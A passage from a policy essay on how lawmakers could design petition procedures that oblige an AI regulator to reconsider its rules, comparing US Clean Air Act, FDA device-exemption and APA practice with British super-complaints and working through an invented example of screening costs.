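The APA requires agencies to answer petitions but leaves most of the procedure to them. A petition trigger, which makes a regulator reconsider a rule by a set date, needs more detail. Lawmakers would have to decide who may file and with what evidence, how long the regulator has, and what happens if it doesn't respond. They would also have to decide what reasons it must give, who reviews a refusal and what it must publish. Laws on air pollution, medical devices and consumer protection already contain versions of most of these provisions.

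### Why advice has not been enough

Advice may not be enough if lawmakers leave the details of a petition right to agencies. The Administrative Conference has advised agencies on petitions since 1986. In 1995 it recommended that they set deadlines for answering petitions, and suggested that the President or Congress impose deadlines if necessary. When it returned to the subject in 2014, staff at some agencies did not know their own procedures.

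The Administrative Conference then made sixteen recommendations. It asked every agency that makes rules to publish written procedures, explain what kind of data makes a petition useful, and put one office in charge of receiving petitions. Agencies should talk to petitioners and consider inviting public comment when they lack information or doubt the petitioner's facts. An agency that misses its target date should explain the delay and set a new date. Agencies should also keep a public log of every petition and update it at least twice a year.

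The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Adoption of Recommendations* (2014) makes clear that none of this binds anyone, and nobody appears to have counted how many agencies followed it. The FTC and the SEC both publish petitions, but the FTC has apparently never decided EPIC's petition on AI, and the SEC refused Thrivent's with the kind of stock explanation the Conference had criticised. Agencies have found it easier to publish petitions than to answer them promptly and properly, so the statute would have to set a deadline for AI petitions.

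### Who may file

The APA lets any interested person file a petition. Under Britain's Enterprise Act 2002, only consumer organisations approved by the government can send the competition regulator a "super-complaint" about a feature of a market that appears to be significantly harming consumers. The regulator has 90 days to publish a response saying whether it will act, and why.

Approved bodies have used this power sparingly. They sent the competition regulator about fifteen super-complaints between 2002 and 2018, and most led to further work. In 2005 the advice charity Citizens Advice complained about payment protection insurance, which lenders sold with loans to cover the repayments if a borrower fell ill or lost their job. Many borrowers could never have claimed on it. The regulator began a study, and the Competition Commission banned lenders from selling the insurance at the same time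 as the loan, but the ban took effect more than five years after the complaint. The consumer group Which? complained in 2011 about fees for paying by card, and the government banned excessive ones from April 2013.

Citizens Advice could make its case because people with the same problem kept coming to its offices. Seeing the same problem repeatedly is a good way to find harms spread thinly over many people. The woman in Utah who wrote to the FTC about her son and ChatGPT could describe only one case, but a charity that had heard from hundreds of families could have shown a pattern.

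The Online Safety Act 2023 extends super-complaints to internet services, including some AI chatbots, for example those that search the web. Organisations that meet set criteria, such as independence from the companies concerned, can complain to Ofcom, the communications regulator, about features or conduct that risk significant harm to users or the public. Ofcom has 90 days to respond once it accepts a complaint. The procedure opened only at the end of 2025, so it is too early to judge the results.

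A list of approved petitioners would keep out developers that want to burden a rival, and it would limit the number of petitions. But the government would decide who gets on the list, and it might well leave out a new campaign group or a researcher working alone. Many people who could spot a capability jump work alone or in small teams.

### What evidence a petition needs

Section 307(d)(7)(B) of the Clean Air Act goes further than a right to an answer, because it can oblige the EPA to reconsider a rule. According to the U.S. Code's *Administrative proceedings and judicial review* (2015), the person objecting must show either that it was impracticable to raise the objection during the comment period or that the grounds for it arose afterwards. The objection must also be "of central relevance to the outcome of the rule". If the objection meets both requirements, the EPA must hold a proceeding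 with the same procedural rights as if the information had been available when it proposed the rule, and cannot refuse because it has other priorities.

The time limit is the main weakness for AI rules. New grounds count only if they arise within the period for challenging the rule in court, which is 60 days after the EPA publishes it. The duty to reconsider therefore covers unexpected changes in the final text and evidence that appears soon after publication. If a model released a year after a compute threshold was set showed that the threshold was wrong, nobody could use a provision worded this way to require reconsideration. An AI version could keep both tests and drop the time limit, so that evidence could qualify whenever it appeared.

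"Central relevance" is easier to prove if the regulator has said what the rule depends on. In a companion recommendation on reviewing old rules, the Administrative Conference advised agencies to state a new rule's key assumptions, its intended results in measurable terms, and a date for reassessing it. A researcher could then prove central relevance by disproving one of those assumptions.

A petition should also give officials enough detail to repeat the test, such as which model the researcher used, what instructions they gave it and how often it succeeded. Asking for much more, as the EPA did of the fluoride petitioners, would exclude most outsiders.

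### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an AI regulator receives 300 petitions a year, and 15 of them contain information it does not have. Staff spend one day screening each petition to decide whether it deserves a full study, which takes another ten days. The screening passes 80% of the 15 useful petitions and 10% of the other 285.

The regulator would then study about 40 petitions, of which 12, or about 30%, would be useful. Without a screen, it would study all 300 and find all 15 useful ones, but it would learn something new from only one in twenty. The drawback of the screen is that staff would turn away three useful petitions.

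The table shows how the results change with the screen and the filing rule. The looser screen passes 95% of the useful petitions and 40% of the rest, while the stricter one passes 60% and 2%. The example assumes that approved bodies would send 60 petitions, nine of them useful, if only they could file. The last row assumes that AI drafting raises the number of petitions to 3,000 without adding new information.

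| Design | Filed | Useful | Studied in full | Useful ones found | Staff days | Staff days per useful one found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may file, no screen | 300 | 15 | 300 | 15 | 3,000 | 200 |
| Anyone may file, basic screen | 300 | 15 | 40 | 12 | 705 | 59 |
| Anyone may file, looser screen | 300 | 15 | 128 | 14 | 1,580 | 111 |
| Anyone may file, stricter screen | 300 | 15 | 15 | 9 | 447 | 50 |
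| Approved bodies only, basic screen | 60 | 9 | 12 | 7 | 183 | 25 |
| Anyone may file, basic screen, flood of petitions | 3,000 | 15 | 310 | 12 | 6,105 | 509 |

Restricting who may file takes the least time per useful petition found, but the regulator would learn of only seven of the fifteen problems instead of twelve, and six would never reach it. The stricter screen saves little time per useful petition found and loses three more of them than the basic screen.

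A flood of petitions does the most damage, because a screen that wrongly passes one in ten of nearly 3,000 weak petitions lets through almost 300. Software could remove copies, but it would help less with thousands of different, plausible claims. A regulator could let anyone petition but keep the power to limit filing to approved bodies if the numbers became unmanageable.

Approved bodies might ask to skip the screen. In this example, exempting them would turn up about two more useful petitions but take about 420 more staff days. It would be better to screen their petitions like any others and answer them faster.

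The three petitioners whose useful petitions staff reject could try again. But if all 260 rejected petitioners resubmitted the same material, the regulator would spend about 540 more days to find two or three useful petitions. It could avoid much of this work by accepting a second petition only if it contains something new, as the EU's AI Act does with developers' requests for reassessment.

### The deadline and the regulator's silence

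Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt a type of medical device from its review. This type of petition has the strongest deadline of the models here. Congress created it in the FDA Modernization Act of 1997, and a petition left unanswered for 180 days "shall be deemed granted", according to the FDA's summary of the law.

*Procedures for Class II Device Exemptions from Premarket Notification* (1998) explains how the FDA uses those 180 days. The agency publishes the petition, takes comments for 30 days, checks its records of injuries and recalls, and consults an advisory panel if needed. Among other things, it considers whether users would notice a dangerous change to the device before it hurt anyone. If the petitioner adds information, the FDA generally treats the petition as new and restarts the 180 days. This stops petitioners from saving their best evidence for the last moment, but it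 also delays a decision for those who find better evidence partway through.

Despite the threat of automatic approval, the FDA denied the first four petitions, according to The Gray Sheet's *Four 510(k) Exemption Petitions For Class II Devices Rejected By FDA*. FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemptions From Premarket Notification; Class II Devices* (1999) records that the agency granted some soon afterwards. The trade press noted that few companies besides the manufacturer Abbott were using the procedure. The prompt and detailed refusal that Harrison.ai received suggests that the deadline still works.

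Some British complaints have no fixed deadline, including the super-complaints about policing that approved groups have been able to make since 2018. The first, from Liberty and Southall Black Sisters, concerned police passing victims' immigration details to the Home Office. The groups filed it in December 2018 and got the findings two years later. Three official bodies had investigated the matter thoroughly, which no regulator could do in the 90 days that the competition regulator has. The competition regulator meets that deadline because it usually has to decide only whether a problem deserves a full investigation.

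An AI regulator could follow the same pattern, with 30 days for the screen and another 90 to decide whether the evidence undermines the rule. Rewriting the rule would take longer. Together, the two periods are far shorter than the usual wait in Walters's study, though new models can arrive even faster. The deadline could pause once if officials needed records or access from a developer, so that the developer couldn't use up the time by answering slowly.

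Lawmakers also have to decide what happens if the regulator doesn't answer a petition. Automatic approval, as in the device law, could raise a compute threshold only because officials were busy, and automatic refusal, as in Illinois, would leave the petitioner with nothing. It would be safer to open a review automatically, which would require the regulator to publish the petition and take comments by a set date while the existing rule stayed in place. A mistake would then waste staff time but would not leave the public unprotected.

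### Keeping the rule in force

Companies have used reconsideration to avoid complying with a rule before anyone has changed it. In 2016 the EPA required oil and gas companies to find and repair methane leaks. Industry groups petitioned for reconsideration under section 307(d)(7)(B), saying they had had no chance to comment on some provisions of the final rule. In April 2017 the new administrator, Scott Pruitt, agreed to reopen parts of the rule. On 5 June, two days after the deadline for the first leak surveys, the EPA announced a 90-day suspension of the requirements, backdated to 2 June. It soon proposed to extend the suspension by two years.

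Six environmental groups sued, and the D.C. Circuit ended the suspension by two votes to one in *Clean Air Council v. Pruitt* (2017). The Clean Air Act lets the EPA suspend a rule for up to three months, but only if the objections to it meet the tests that require the agency to reconsider it. The industry groups' objections failed those tests because the groups could have raised them during the comment period. The EPA could still reconsider the rule in the ordinary way, but companies had to comply with it in the meantime.

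The EPA used its general power to make rules to delay a January 2017 rule on preventing chemical disasters by twenty months while it reconsidered the rule. In *Air Alliance Houston v. EPA* (2018), the U.S. Court of Appeals overturned that delay too, holding that the agency could not use this power to avoid the three-month limit.

An AI law should contain a similar limit, or no power to suspend a rule at all. During a three-month suspension, a developer could release a model that would otherwise have needed safety tests. If a petitioner shows that a rule is too weak, the regulator might need the power to impose a stricter one for a few months while it decides. This power could also be abused, so the stricter rule should require published evidence of serious danger and end automatically.

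### Reasons and review

A useful answer to a petition would state whether the petitioner's evidence is sound and whether the rule's assumptions still hold. A regulator could refuse to reopen a rule because of more urgent work, but it would have to name that work and explain why it comes first, as OSHA did when it refused to regulate metalworking fluids. Even then, it would have to respond to the evidence, because other petitioners and the regulator itself may need that response later.

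Under the Clean Air Act, a person whose petition for reconsideration the EPA denies can go straight to a federal appeals court. Courts will not review a decision to reconsider unless the agency also suspends the rule, because, as the D.C. Circuit explained in the methane case, the decision only begins a process that may leave the rule unchanged. Opponents have to wait for the outcome. This is sensible, since companies could otherwise sue to stop a regulator from looking at new evidence. But it also means no court can stop an administration from reopening a rule within weeks for a company it favours.

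In the United States, a law giving outsiders the right to an answer would not guarantee that a court would hear their case, because they would still have to show a concrete injury. The EU has a partial solution for environmental law. Since 2006, environmental groups that meet certain conditions have been able to ask an EU institution to review its own decision. A group that gets an unsatisfactory reply can challenge the reply in court without having to prove that the original decision concerned the group individually. EU lawmakers could extend this to AI.

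Courts also review regulators' responses to British super-complaints. In 2009 the beer drinkers' group CAMRA complained about contracts that force pub landlords to buy beer from the companies that own their pubs. The regulator decided within the 90 days to take no action. CAMRA challenged the decision in a specialist tribunal, and the regulator agreed to consult the public and reconsider. A year after its first decision, it reached the same conclusion.

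Judges are good at checking whether an official has dealt with a piece of evidence, but they are less suited to deciding whether a test of a model's hacking ability was fair. Litigation is also slow, as the fluoride petitioners found. An independent expert body could review refusals first. The EU already has a scientific panel for AI, and lawmakers could let a majority of its members require a second answer from the regulator within, say, 60 days. Courts would then decide only whether the regulator had answered.

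### What the regulator publishes

A public log lets outsiders see whether officials treat petitioners alike. The FDA's *CDRH Petitions* lists who petitioned the agency about a medical device, what they asked for, and when the agency received and answered each petition.

An AI regulator that published petitions but changed rules through private dealings with developers would give a misleading picture of who influences its rules. Wagner and colleagues found that only about a third of the rule revisions they studied went through formal public comment. Nearly three-quarters of the EPA's changes to its chemical testing rules came from agreements with manufacturers. The agency usually reached these agreements by letter and published them together once a year, often with no explanation. Most of the changes were small, but in one case five revisions over six years added up to a significant change.

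AI petitions are unusual in that their best evidence may be dangerous to publish. A researcher who proves that a model can help make a weapon might have to include the instructions. An existing FDA procedure could be adapted to address this. According to the FDA's February 2026 notice on device exemptions, people who comment on its proposals can send two copies, one marked confidential for officials and one for the public with the sensitive parts blacked out. The public copy of an AI petition could describe the ability and how reliably the model showed it, but leave out how to reproduce it.

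### Would reviews and inspections find more?

Every deadline for answering petitions gives petitioners some control over what officials do next. The Administrative Conference warned that petitions can weaken an agency's ability to set its own agenda and weigh its priorities together. The deadlines for wildlife petitions had that effect. A small AI regulator would probably have only a few people who can test for dangerous abilities. If petitions took up their time, nobody would be looking at the problems that outsiders cannot see.

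Inspection is the strongest alternative to petitions. In the example, the regulator spends 59 staff days for each useful petition. If inspecting a developer takes 20 staff days, inspections are a better use of staff time when more than about one in three reveals something new. In the flood, one in 25 is enough. These figures are also invented, but inspectors do have an advantage because they can read internal records and test unreleased models. The researchers from METR and Redwood needed only days at OpenAI to explain the attack on Hugging Face, but they knew where to look because the attack was already public. Inspectors who arrived in June without a tip might have missed the message board.

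Mandatory reporting costs a regulator even less, because the developer does the work. It suits incidents and test scores, which a company can measure. It works less well for harms that a company has not noticed or has a reason to play down, and the regulator needs another source to find out that a report is missing.

Scheduled reviews do not depend on anyone complaining, and they let officials consider a whole set of rules at once. The device law allows a direct comparison with petitions, because the FDA can also exempt devices on its own initiative. In January 1998 it exempted 62 types in a single notice, shortly before its first petitioners failed. Since 2016 the law has required the FDA to publish a list of further exemptions at least every five years, "as FDA determines appropriate". The agency issued one in 2017, but the next, which proposed to exempt 24 types, did not appear until February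 2026, almost nine years later. That list covers electronic stethoscopes without algorithms, so the newest ones, which use algorithms, stay under review.

Formal reviews have changed few rules elsewhere. In the study by Wagner and colleagues, more than 99% of revisions came from agencies' everyday work rather than from the periodic reviews that Congress or a president had ordered. Agencies mostly revised rules because something had gone wrong. The researchers relied on the reasons agencies gave, which may hide political pressure, but an agency that had carried out a review for the White House would probably have said so to get the credit. Critics quoted by the Administrative Conference say that agencies have little incentive to examine their own rules rigorously, and others say that such reviews favour weakening rules over strengthening them.

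Most of these findings support having a regulator that learns of problems as they arise, whether from its own inspectors, developers' reports or outsiders. Petitions probably take the most resources per discovery of the three, but they are the only one that does not depend on the regulator or the companies choosing to look. Lawmakers could limit the burden by tying petitions to the review timetable. If the Commission had to review its compute threshold every year, for example, officials could consider most petitions together at the next review. Only a petition with evidence of serious danger would bring the review forward.
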